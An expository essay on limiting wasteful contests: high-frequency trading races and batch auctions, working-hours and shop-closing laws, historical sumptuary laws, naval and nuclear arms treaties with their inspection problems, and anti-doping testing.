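### Counting races on the London Stock Exchange

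The public record of an order book shows only messages that succeed. If nine snipers chase the same quote, the record shows one trade and none of the eight failed attempts, so a researcher cannot tell that there was a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the failed messages as well. Two of the researchers worked at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can legally require an exchange to supply its data.

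The researchers studied trading in the 350 largest UK companies over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports that the data included 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days. The researchers looked for moments when several firms tried to take or cancel the same quotes and some were too late. They compared the price in each race with the market price shortly afterwards to estimate how much the winner gained.

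The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The figure depends on how much time may separate two messages in the same race. It was 44% under the broadest definition, which allowed up to 3 milliseconds.

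An average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But at 537 races a day, the total for a single company's shares comes to more than £1,000 a day. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth about $5 billion a year. This estimate is much less certain than the London figures because it assumes that nine weeks on one exchange are representative.

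The six most active firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. They made about 80% of the trades that picked off quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so money flowed, on balance, from other market participants to these six.

Race profits equalled 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%, so an investor who trades £10,000 of shares pays about 53 pence. Investors paid a total spread of just over 3 basis points, and the study estimates that ending latency arbitrage would cut this cost by 17%. That projection leaves out any new costs that auctions might create. Budish helped to devise the batch-auction proposal, so he has a stake in the result, but the failed messages are direct evidence that the races happen.

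### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan provides a test of those costs because it moved in the opposite direction. On 23 March 2020, its stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies over three-month periods before and after the switch, leaving out the start of the pandemic. They paired each company with a similar one in South Korea, where the trading system had not changed.

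The effective spread, which is the cost investors pay to trade, has two parts. Price impact is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, which includes losses to snipers. The realised spread is what the market maker keeps for its other costs and profit. The last column of the table adjusts for changes in Korea and for differences in trading volume, volatility and trade size.

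| | Auctions (basis points) | Continuous trading (basis points) | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Realised spread | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | 22.38 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

The increase in price impact is close to what the London study implies. Races caused about 31% of price impact there, so adding races to a market that had none would raise price impact by about 45%. The fall in the realised spread suggests that continuous trading also had benefits, possibly because market makers could sell unwanted shares sooner.

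The adjusted changes are not fully consistent with each other. In the unadjusted averages, price impact rose by 3.8 basis points and the realised spread fell by 2.7, so investors paid more. But the adjusted estimates imply that price impact rose by about 1.7 basis points (36.4% of 4.66) and the realised spread fell by about 1.9 (10.9% of 17.73), so the two changes nearly cancel out. The increase in price impact is therefore better established than the increase in total cost. Price impact rose most in the most heavily traded shares. In the least traded shares, the two changes offset each other and investors paid about the same as before.

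Citadel Securities, a large market maker, reaches the opposite conclusion about Taiwan. It reports that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled, and that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars in a year. Its estimate of savings is weak because it uses price movements over two minutes as a stand-in for spreads, and these movements can shrink for reasons unrelated to trading costs. Its count of shares on offer during the auction period includes only orders left over after each auction, so it misses those that had just traded.

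Citadel Securities also says that volume in Taiwan rose by 15% after allowing for growth in Hong Kong. That figure is the difference in percentage points between a 95% rise in Taiwan and an 80% rise in Hong Kong. Relative to Hong Kong's volume, Taiwan's rose by about 8%.

Neither study completely isolates the effect of the auctions. Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) explains that the exchange introduced several new types of order on the day it launched continuous trading, including orders to trade at any available price. Taiwan's auctions were also 50 times further apart than the ones Budish and colleagues suggest, so auctions every tenth of a second might give market makers much of the benefit they gained from continuous trading.

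Continuous trading also did not clearly make prices more accurate. Indriawan and colleagues measured how predictable price changes were and how quickly share prices reflected market-wide movements. Some of these measures improved, some got worse and others did not change.

### Speed bumps and message taxes

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to some or all incoming orders. It changes less than a batch auction does, because the exchange still processes orders one at a time.

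The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange adjusts automatically to follow prices on other exchanges. IEX receives those prices without the delay, so it can update a pegged order before a sniper reaches it. An equal delay does not by itself protect a market maker's stale quote, because the cancellation is delayed as long as the sniper's order, which leaves the sequence in which they arrive unchanged.

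Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that trade against existing quotes. With a delay of 3 milliseconds, a market maker that is 100 microseconds slower than the fastest sniper still has time to cancel its quotes. But it can also cancel them when an ordinary investor is trying to trade, which makes its displayed prices less reliable. Market makers would also keep racing to be first in the queue at each new price.

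Aquilina and colleagues list proposals for speed bumps from IEX in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016, and Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. They find no broad agreement among regulators about which rules were appropriate.

Shkilko and Sokolov, cited by Indriawan and colleagues, found that US effective spreads fell by 2.6% when rain or snow slowed the fastest traders and disrupted some latency-arbitrage strategies. But speed can also help investors. In Sweden, effective spreads fell by 2% after the exchange offered market makers a faster connection that helped them manage their holdings. In Japan, they fell by 10% after an upgrade made the whole exchange faster. A rule that slows everyone down may therefore give up some of these savings. A batch auction still lets firms use fast computers but makes a tiny lead worth little.

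France in 2012 and Italy in 2013 introduced taxes on orders that a firm cancelled or changed within half a second, once these exceeded a set share of its orders. Such a tax is poorly suited to curbing latency arbitrage. A successful sniper has made a trade and has nothing to cancel, so the tax misses it, but the tax does discourage other firms from withdrawing stale quotes in time. Both countries exempted market making, which avoids much of that harm but also means the tax applies to fewer orders.

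Taxing trades instead of messages does not necessarily end the race either. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers. It kept these rates when its exchange switched to continuous trading, and price impact still rose.

### Why exchanges keep the race going

*Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) reports that all 13 US stock exchanges used continuous order books in early 2019. If auctions would save investors money, an exchange that offered them should be able to attract customers from the others.

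Their answer is that exchanges profit from the race. A trader can buy the same share on any exchange, so competition keeps trading fees low. But only the exchange can sell the fastest feed of its prices or rent out space beside its computers, called co-location. Snipers and the market makers trying to escape them need both, so the exchange can collect part of the $90 in the earlier example.

An exchange that switched to batch auctions would make these products less valuable. If its auctions proved popular, rivals could copy them and compete away any higher fees it had hoped to charge. The published version of the paper, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024), shows that an inefficient design can persist in these conditions, because an exchange's gain from changing it differs from society's. Unlike these exchanges, a sports league that limits spending doesn't usually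 sell its teams what they would spend the money on.

Exchanges also earn fees on trading volume, and races generate a lot of it. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), a later summary of the Taiwan study, reports that continuous trading drove away some other business but attracted more than enough latency arbitrage to replace it, which increased the exchange's revenue.

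By late 2021 Cboe was the only US exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions. It planned to hold them on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, alongside that exchange's continuous order book. Traders who prefer the race could stay in the continuous market, so the auctions would provide an alternative to the race without ending it.

### Batch auctions in crypto markets

Blockchains, the shared databases that record cryptocurrency transactions, process trades in batches called blocks. If the trades in a block take effect one after another at different prices, unlike in a batch auction, traders compete for the best position within the block, often by paying whoever assembles it. CoW Protocol, a trading service on the Ethereum blockchain, instead groups orders together and has specialist firms compete to fill them.

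An auction on a blockchain still gives an advantage to a trader who can bid later than others. Suppose bidding for a token closes at noon, and most traders must send their bids a tenth of a second before then to meet the deadline. A trader with a faster connection can spend that tenth of a second watching prices on other exchanges, then bid only if the token has become more valuable. Holding auctions less often gives this trader fewer chances to profit but does not remove the advantage in each auction.

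The advantage can also affect who controls the blockchain. Moallemi, Pai and Robinson (2025), in *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions*, warn that the incentive to gain time puts pressure on decentralization, the spread of control across many independent computers. For example, if computers close to a major exchange can run auctions more profitably, operators have a reason to place their computers there, much as trading firms pay to place theirs beside a stock exchange's.

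## Why have limits on working hours outlasted limits on luxury?

Many countries limit working hours by law, but Europe's sumptuary laws, which restricted luxuries such as fine clothing, disappeared after several centuries. *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) dates the earliest medieval one to Genoa in 1157, and a German town was still collecting fines for forbidden clothes in 1714. Legal limits on factory hours began only in the nineteenth century. They have survived partly because the workers who benefit are numerous and have a reason to report breaches. But the limits also exempt some of the jobs in which people compete hardest by working long hours.

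### Long hours as a signal

Junior lawyers at large firms, called associates, compete to become partners. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, trace associates' long hours to the way partners share income. In a firm with ten equal partners, a partner who brings in an extra $100,000 keeps only $10,000 of it. Each partner therefore wants colleagues who would work hard anyway. The firm cannot observe that trait directly, so it looks at how many hours each associate bills to clients. Associates then work too many hours to look like hard workers.

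In a simplified example, half of a firm's associates are keen and half are ordinary, and the firm will promote half of all its associates. Becoming a partner is worth 100. Each weekly hour beyond 45 subtracts 3 from that for a keen associate and 5 for an ordinary one. An ordinary associate would work up to 20 extra hours for a guaranteed promotion, so keen associates have to work 65 hours to stand out. They become partners and gain 40 after subtracting 60 for the extra hours. The ordinary associates stay at 45 hours and gain nothing.

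If nobody may work more than 48 hours, everyone works 48 and has an even chance of promotion. Keen associates then gain 41 on average and ordinary ones 35, so both do better than before. The partners do worse, because half the people they now promote are ordinary. An associate who asks for shorter hours on her own reveals that she is not keen, which makes it hard for associates to bargain for a limit one at a time.

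Landers and colleagues' data come from two large law firms, too few to show how common the pattern is, but other surveys also found that many associates would like to work less. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of associates said they would take less pay for fewer billable hours, though the magazine calls its survey unscientific. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reported in 2024 that more than half of the youngest associates in another survey would make the same trade. Among partners, billable hours alone did not predict higher pay, but bringing in work and charging higher rates did. That fits the idea that long hours matter more for becoming a partner than for success afterwards.

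These surveys ask associates about their own hours, but the rat-race argument depends on what they would choose if their colleagues also worked less. An experiment described by Newswise comes closer to testing that, because a researcher asked 104 people how long they would want to work under various conditions. A large majority said they would adjust their hours to how long others were working. The choices were hypothetical, like Frank's choices between houses and holidays.

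Long hours can also harm people outside the contest. Equitable Growth's *Overworked America* (2016) argues that they reduce the number of jobs available and force some people with caregiving responsibilities out of a profession. A firm that promotes people for working long hours may therefore miss some of its best candidates.

### Overtime pay and opt-outs

Governments can set a maximum working week or make long weeks more expensive. US federal law sets no maximum for adults, but it imposes a soft cap by requiring employers to pay most hourly workers one and a half times their normal rate beyond 40 hours a week. Employers can sometimes offset this premium by lowering basic pay. For example, a worker paid $20 an hour with no overtime premium earns $1,000 for 50 hours. An employer who had to pay the premium could keep the total at about $1,000 by cutting the basic rate to $18.18. A minimum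 wage or competition for staff may prevent such a cut.

The premium does not affect the law firm in the example at all, because the federal rules exempt lawyers and many other salaried professionals.

Britain limits the average working week to 48 hours, normally measured over 17 weeks. Most adult workers can sign a written opt-out, though airline crew and some other transport workers cannot. Employers may not dismiss workers for refusing to sign, and workers can later cancel the opt-out by giving notice. These protections help workers who simply want a shorter week, but they do much less for those competing for promotion, because a manager can favour people who work longer without openly punishing anyone.

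Suppose the associates in the example may opt out of the 48-hour limit. If one keen associate opts out and works 55 hours, she is certain of promotion and gains 70 instead of 41. An ordinary associate who does the same and is mistaken for a keen one gains 50 instead of 35. Keen associates then have to work even longer to stand out, and hours climb back to 65.

| | Keen associate's hours | Ordinary associate's hours | Keen associate's gain | Ordinary associate's gain |
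|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 65 | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| Limit of 48 | 48 | 48 | 41 | 35 |
| Limit of 48 with an opt-out | 65 | 45 | 40 | 0 |

Each associate signs the waiver voluntarily, yet none ends up better off than they would be with no limit. A helmet rule that each hockey player could waive would have the same weakness.

The example describes a promotion contest, but many people who opt out may just want to earn more. In a US government survey from May 1985, about a quarter of workers wanted more hours and more money, only 8% wanted fewer hours and proportionately less money, and well over half were satisfied with what they had (Shank 1986). A strict cap would protect people in jobs like the associates', but it would also stop workers who want longer hours from working them. An opt-out lets those workers do so, but it fails where a limit on the contest would help most.

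### Shop-closing laws

Shops compete on opening hours as well as on price. Suppose two similar shops each earn 1,000 a day, and staying open for two more hours costs 150. If only one stays open late, it takes 300 of the other's trade and earns 1,150, while its rival earns 700. If both do, each earns 850. A law that makes both close early saves each 150, but it inconveniences customers who can only shop in the evening.

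A law that sets the same closing time for every shop tends to help small shops compete with large ones. A supermarket can spread the cost of an evening shift over many sales, whereas a family that runs a small shop may have nobody to work the extra hours.

Germany regulated shop opening hours nationally until 2006, when its states took over. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that most state parliaments voted that November to lift most of the restrictions. Limits on Sunday trading remained. Berlin, for example, allowed shops to open on up to ten Sundays a year, four of them before Christmas.

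Economists disagree about how deregulating shopping hours affects jobs. *Product Market Deregulation and Employment Outcomes* (Senftleben-König, 2014) compared states that liberalised at different times and estimated a loss equivalent to 19,000 full-time jobs. Most of the loss was in small shops, whose number fell significantly. But *The employment effect of deregulating shopping hours* (Bossler and Oberfichtner, 2017) found that food shops gained 0.4 workers each, or 4%. The gain came from part-time work and from large shops.

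The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. If a shop replaces one 40-hour employee with three people who work ten hours each, it has two more workers but a quarter less paid work. Bossler and Oberfichtner also studied only food shops, and they warned in an earlier version of their paper that the result's statistical significance depends on assumptions about how errors are correlated.

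The studies agree more closely about who lost. In *After work shopping*, Paul (2015) found from a household survey that people became more likely to have a job, mainly because of part-time jobs with very short hours, but workers in small firms became less likely to have one. The old law had apparently protected small shops and their full-time jobs.

Whether that protection was worthwhile depends on how much weight one gives to customers' interests. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Regulating shop opening hours harms both consumers and workers* argues that closing laws shelter inefficient shops and may not protect consumers from price increases. The institute favours free markets. The German studies do not test its claim about prices because they measured employment.

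Customers' convenience may also explain why Germany kept loosening its law on shop opening hours. After Germany extended the hours in 1996, two research institutes studied the results for the government. Eurofound reports that turnover and employment had done badly, yet one of the institutes, Ifo, still recommended longer hours. Customers can value evening shopping even if they do not buy more in total.

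### What sumptuary laws restricted

A closing law applies the same hours to every shop, but sumptuary laws usually set different limits for people of different rank. An English law of 1483 allowed only the king, the queen and the king's close family to wear cloth of gold or purple silk. Other laws restricted the size and extravagance of weddings and baptisms, and some hosts had to submit a guest list several days in advance.

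Competition over clothing was costly. In some family inventories from Renaissance Florence, clothes made up 40% of the household's wealth. A preacher there claimed that women might spend more than 60 florins on a pair of shoes, at a time when a skilled worker earned about 37 florins a year. Such prices were exceptional, and fairly fashionable shoes cost between 1 and 6 florins.

Rulers defended limits on luxury on moral grounds or argued that people who spent less on luxuries could pay more tax. Desierto and Koyama think the main purpose was to protect the status of elites. In their account, nobles and established merchants wanted to keep a visible distance between themselves and the class just below them. They could do that by dressing more richly or by forcing others to dress more plainly. Such a limit differs from one that all the contestants would choose, because one group imposed it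 on another.

Enforcement often targeted sellers as well as wearers. Florence fined tailors more heavily than the people who wore the garments they made, and Venice fined and imprisoned shoemakers whose platforms were too high. French law gave informers part of the fine. But enforcing these laws was unpopular work, and in 1427 Florence could not find enough citizens to serve on its enforcement board.

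Later evidence suggests that people often obeyed these laws, which historians once tended to dismiss as ineffective. Among 160 wills left by late medieval English artisans, one historian found only one possible violation, a silk girdle, though some of these artisans may have been unable to afford silk. In the German town of Wildberg, which had about 1,300 inhabitants, officials fined 110 people in a single year for wearing forbidden garments. The fines show that officials enforced the law seriously, but also that many people disobeyed it.

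### Why elites passed these laws and then gave them up

Desierto and Koyama's model predicts that elites pass most sumptuary laws at middling incomes. Suppose elites compare the cost of enforcement with how much it reduces other people's spending on fine clothes. In a poor town where ordinary citizens spend only 5 on such clothes, paying 10 to stop them isn't worthwhile. When citizens can afford to spend 30 and enforcement still costs 10, a law that cuts their spending by 25 is worthwhile. Once citizens are rich enough to risk the fines, enforcement might cost 40 and cut their spending by only 30. The elite would then widen the gap more by spending the 40 on its own clothes.

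Fines can keep a law against luxury worthwhile for longer, because they help pay for enforcement. Venice charged fines of up to 25 ducats, eight times the monthly fee of the notary who handled the cases. A very rich elite, such as the Medici in Florence, has less need of such a law because it can outspend almost anybody.

To test the model, Desierto and Koyama compiled 1,181 European laws limiting luxury, passed between 1100 and 1850. Countries with very low or very high incomes passed few, and those in between passed the most. Over the range where the number of laws rose with income, an extra $100 of yearly income per person was associated with about 2 to 2.5 more laws per century. Estimates of medieval income are unreliable, and the relationship is weaker and less precisely estimated when the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries.

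A separate test uses plague outbreaks in Italian cities. Plague killed many workers, which raised the wages of the survivors and let more of them buy fine clothes. In the two decades after an outbreak, a city passed about a fifth more sumptuary laws. Before the Black Death of 1348, cities that later had many outbreaks had followed much the same trend as other cities, so the difference is unlikely to predate the plague. Plague could still have influenced lawmakers in other ways, for example by making them more afraid of disorder.

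The effect was strong in republics and weak or absent in cities under a single ruler. Desierto and Koyama expected this because elites in republics took a smaller share of total income and were less far ahead of the class below them, which made the contest over status tighter.

The Italian figures end in 1500, so they can be used to test explanations for the rise of sumptuary laws but not for their decline. Both datasets count laws without recording what each law contained or whether it only renewed an old one. A city that repeated a ban because nobody obeyed it therefore looks stricter than a city whose first ban worked.

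In France, where the data do cover the decline, the number of laws rose with income and later fell. By the eighteenth century, critics complained that people replaced forbidden luxuries with ones the law did not mention. Cheap silks had already spread to the lower classes. In England, ready-made gowns cost eight shillings, perhaps a week's wages for a working woman. The decline of the guilds, the trade associations that had helped police workshops, also made sellers harder to control.

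In *The Fabric of Everyday Life*, Gillain discusses an engraving that mocks compliance. A French courtier has exchanged his lavish clothes for a plainer outfit after a new edict, and he claims in a rhyme, not very convincingly, to approve of the change. Bans may also have drawn attention to what they prohibited. The English law of 1483 reserved purple silk for the royal family, which made it clear to everyone that this fabric carried the most prestige. Counting laws cannot establish whether that made people want it more.

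Parliament repealed England's clothing laws in 1604, while other European governments were still passing them.

### Why hours were easier to limit

Limits on working hours are simpler to apply than limits on luxury were. An hours law can apply one number to most jobs, and employers who pay by the hour already keep a record. Enforcing a clothing law meant deciding whether a particular fabric was on the list and whether the wearer's rank allowed it. Lawmakers had to keep adding new products, and a prosperous merchant could look much like a nobleman. Visibility does not explain why hours limits have lasted longer, because anyone in the street could see a silk gown, while a lawyer can work at home unobserved.

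Limits on working hours also give employees a reason to report violations, since they are the victims when a boss demands illegal hours. A woman who wore a forbidden silk dress had bought it willingly from a tailor who profited from the sale, so French officials had to pay outsiders to inform on them. Employees lose their reason to complain when they want the long hours themselves, as ambitious associates do.

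Substitution weakens limits on both hours and luxury, but it weakens hours limits less. If factory workers have to work faster before going home at six, they lose some of the benefit but still have their evenings. If an elite bans silk and merchants wear expensive lace instead, the elite gains almost nothing, because it cared only about looking different. German shops had fewer ways around a closing time, but most states still lifted their weekday limits because they burdened so many customers.

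Hours laws may also have lasted because they include legal ways around the limit. Overtime premiums, exemptions for professionals and Britain's opt-out let employers and ambitious workers exceed it without having to campaign for its repeal. Limits on hours are therefore easier to keep where they interfere little with competition for promotion.

Some places still limit luxury. The Common Reader's *Silk and Gold and Caviar All Round* counts luxury taxes, import tariffs and corporate dress codes among the modern counterparts of luxury limits. Tajikistan has limited the number of wedding guests since 2007, with the stated aim of sparing poor families ruinous expense. Unlike the old clothing laws, this limit is the same for rich and poor, and an inspector can check it by counting the guests. Families can still compete over anything the law does not limit.

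## Can a limit hold when breaches are hard to detect?

Arms treaties and anti-doping rules both limit contests in which a secret breach can decide the result. Arms treaties have worked best for things too large to hide, such as battleships and missile silos, though rivals then competed in whatever the treaties left out. Anti-doping rules cover substances that can leave the body within days, and surveys suggest that tests catch only a small share of athletes who dope.

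### When cheating pays

Cheating is profitable when the gain from it exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. In the two-player Tullock contest with a cap of 10, a contestant who secretly spends 21.6 while the other obeys the cap raises its expected net gain from 40 to 46.8, an increase of 6.8. With a penalty of 50, cheating is profitable if the inspector catches one cheat in ten (an expected penalty of 5) but not if the inspector catches one in five (an expected penalty of 10). The break-even detection rate is about 14%.

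A stricter cap needs closer inspection. Under a cap of 1, a contestant gains 32 by secretly spending 9, so the inspector has to catch 64% of cheats to deter cheating with the same penalty.

Raising the penalty does not always reduce cheating, because the inspector also responds to incentives. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 2 and always finds a breach if there is one, and that catching a cheat is worth 20 to the inspector. Inspecting is worthwhile only if contestants cheat more than 10% of the time. If they cheat less, the inspector stops looking and cheating becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, contestants cheat 10% of the time and the inspector checks about 14% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 100 halves the rate of inspection but leaves the rate of cheating at 10%, whereas halving the cost of an inspection halves the rate of cheating. An inspector who can commit in advance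 to checking 15% of the time removes any reason to cheat.

### Battleships and cruisers

Britain, the United States and Japan were racing to build warships when they met in Washington in 1921. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap enough to bring their fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, recounts that Japan first held out for 10:10:7. It accepted the lower ratio after the other two let it scrap an old battleship instead of the new *Mutsu* and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases.

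The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 turned the ratio into limits on total tonnage. It also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The last column of the table shows limits that the three main powers added in London in 1930.

| | Capital ships, 1922 (tons) | Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | Heavy cruisers, 1930 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 |
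| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |

The treaty had no inspectors and did not need them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a capital ship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it long before it was ready. Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought these hardly mattered because it would notice a large one.

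The treaty's weakness was that it allowed any number of smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and navies began building cruisers up to that size. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them because Britain and the United States could not agree on what counted as equality between a fleet of large cruisers and a fleet of small ones. They found a formula two years later, which made the London limits possible.

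Japan had come to demand naval equality with Britain and the United States, and in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty. Both that treaty and the London Naval Treaty expired two years later. Since Japan left openly, better inspection would not have saved them. The treaties had held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, although other forms of arming continued.

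### Launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with missiles. Their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to a 1972 agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. The United States had about 1,700 and the Soviet Union about 2,350. Similar talks in 1964 had failed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission.

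Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit that number. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon submarine missiles with about ten each. Together these 1,046 missiles carried about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union soon deployed similar missiles. The agreement left out warheads partly because they were hard to inspect and partly because the United States led in this technology and was reluctant to give it up.

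### Why states refuse inspectors

On-site inspectors can count warheads, but they may also see things that would help their own country win a war. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. They reason that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always agree on enough inspection to make cheating unprofitable, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

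Their model extends the simple inspection game to a case where no court can impose a penalty, so the punishment for cheating is the collapse of the deal. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 2 a year and has a 10% chance of success each year. Success is worth 60 more to the state than what it would have after a collapse, so a year of cheating is worth 4 on average. Compliance earns the state a benefit of 20, which it loses if the programme succeeds and becomes public, or if the other side detects it first. If future benefits are not discounted, the other side has to detect at least 11% of unfinished programmes each year to deter cheating. If the programme had a 20% chance of success each year, the other side would have to detect at least 37.5%.

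The inspected state can also safely reveal only so much. Beyond that point, the other side would gain more by using what it had learned, in an attack or a faster build-up, than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than is safe, no deal is possible.

The weapon partly determines which side of that line a deal falls on. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material for a bomb, so inspectors can watch them without visiting military bases. Turning that material into a weapon is quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, and checking for it could mean visits to many bases. As with the stricter cap in the Tullock contest, a ban on nuclear weapons also needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power much more under a ban.

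Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in negotiations between the world wars. France wanted inspections to verify limits on armies and air forces, since factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and conscripts could quickly enlarge an army. Britain refused because its military stocks had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", and France would have learned from inspections that Britain could not keep its promise to defend France.

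Iraq is a more disputed case. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security, so an inspector who questioned its staff could learn how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing the danger. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

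Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was banned without learning the technical details of the permitted ones.

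Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on other countries' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019. In a treaty between two countries, punishing a breach usually means releasing the other side from its limits too, so the victim has a reason to wait.

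### Three rivals instead of two

Zagare's chapter explains why a third country makes agreement harder. In his model, each of three states either arms or holds back. A state that holds back bears a cost of 3 and creates benefits worth 6, such as a lower risk of war, which all three share equally. (These are Zagare's payoffs multiplied by three to avoid fractions.)

| States that hold back | Payoff to each state that holds back | Payoff to each state that arms |
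|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 | – |
| Two | 1 | 4 |
| One | −1 | 2 |
| None | – | 0 |

Each state gains 1 by arming, whatever the others do, yet all three are worse off if all arm than if none do. With two states, the only problem is keeping each from cheating the other. With three, two states that agree to hold back while the third arms get 1 each, which is better than an arms race, but either could get 2 by breaking the agreement. Every pair therefore faces its own prisoner's dilemma inside the larger one. Laboratory experiments have found less cooperation with three players than with two, although larger groups cooperate more if the gains from cooperation grow faster than the group.

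A pair that does hold together can persuade the third state to accept a limit by offering it a larger payoff. If all three show restraint, their payoffs total 9. The pair can offer the outsider 5, which is more than the 4 it gets by arming alone, and keep 2 each instead of 1. Zagare sees this pattern in the Washington talks, where Britain and the United States agreed first and then made concessions to Japan. In Geneva, the two could not agree, so they could not make a joint offer.

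This works only if two states gain by holding back without the third, meaning that Schelling's *k* is two. If each state's restraint created benefits worth 4 instead of 6, two states holding back alone would lose, and only an agreement among all three could help.

### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Unlike SALT I, it limited warheads directly, and inspectors could visit bases to check how many warheads a particular missile carried. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin blamed Western military support for Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026).

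The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing its limits if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not follow up. He later called for a completely new agreement. In IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026), the US official Thomas DiNanno argues that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer makes sense while China's arsenal is growing.

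Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal remains far smaller than those of Russia and the United States. Russia has about 5,460 warheads and the United States about 5,180, while China is thought to have several hundred. A treaty that fixed the present ratio would put China in a much weaker position than the one Japan rejected in 1934. Equal limits would let China build up or require Russia and the United States to make very deep cuts.

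US and Russian negotiators agreed that week to start new talks quickly and to restore contacts between their armed forces. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without a new treaty, and on 28 September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks on a replacement had not begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

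Coe and Vaynman's theory does not explain New START's lapse well. Both sides had accepted the treaty's inspections for years, so they had found a level of inspection that was informative enough and safe enough. The treaty lapsed because of a war and a third rival.

### How sport looks for doping

Athletes tempted to dope face much the same choice as Schelling's hockey players without helmets. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, sets common rules for most international sport. National agencies and sports federations collect blood and urine samples, and WADA-accredited laboratories test them.

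Because many drugs leave the body quickly, testers also visit athletes at home and in training without warning. Top athletes must say where testers can find them for one hour of each day. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a violation. Laboratories can keep samples for up to ten years and test them again as methods improve, which raises the chance of detection.

Testers use the athlete biological passport to look for the effects of doping instead of the drug. They compare an athlete's blood and urine results with the same person's earlier ones. Suppose an athlete's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has always been between 140 and 155 grams per litre. A reading of 172 with unusually few young red cells could mean a transfusion, because the body makes fewer new cells when it already has too many. Experts then examine the record and consider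 other explanations, such as illness or training at altitude.

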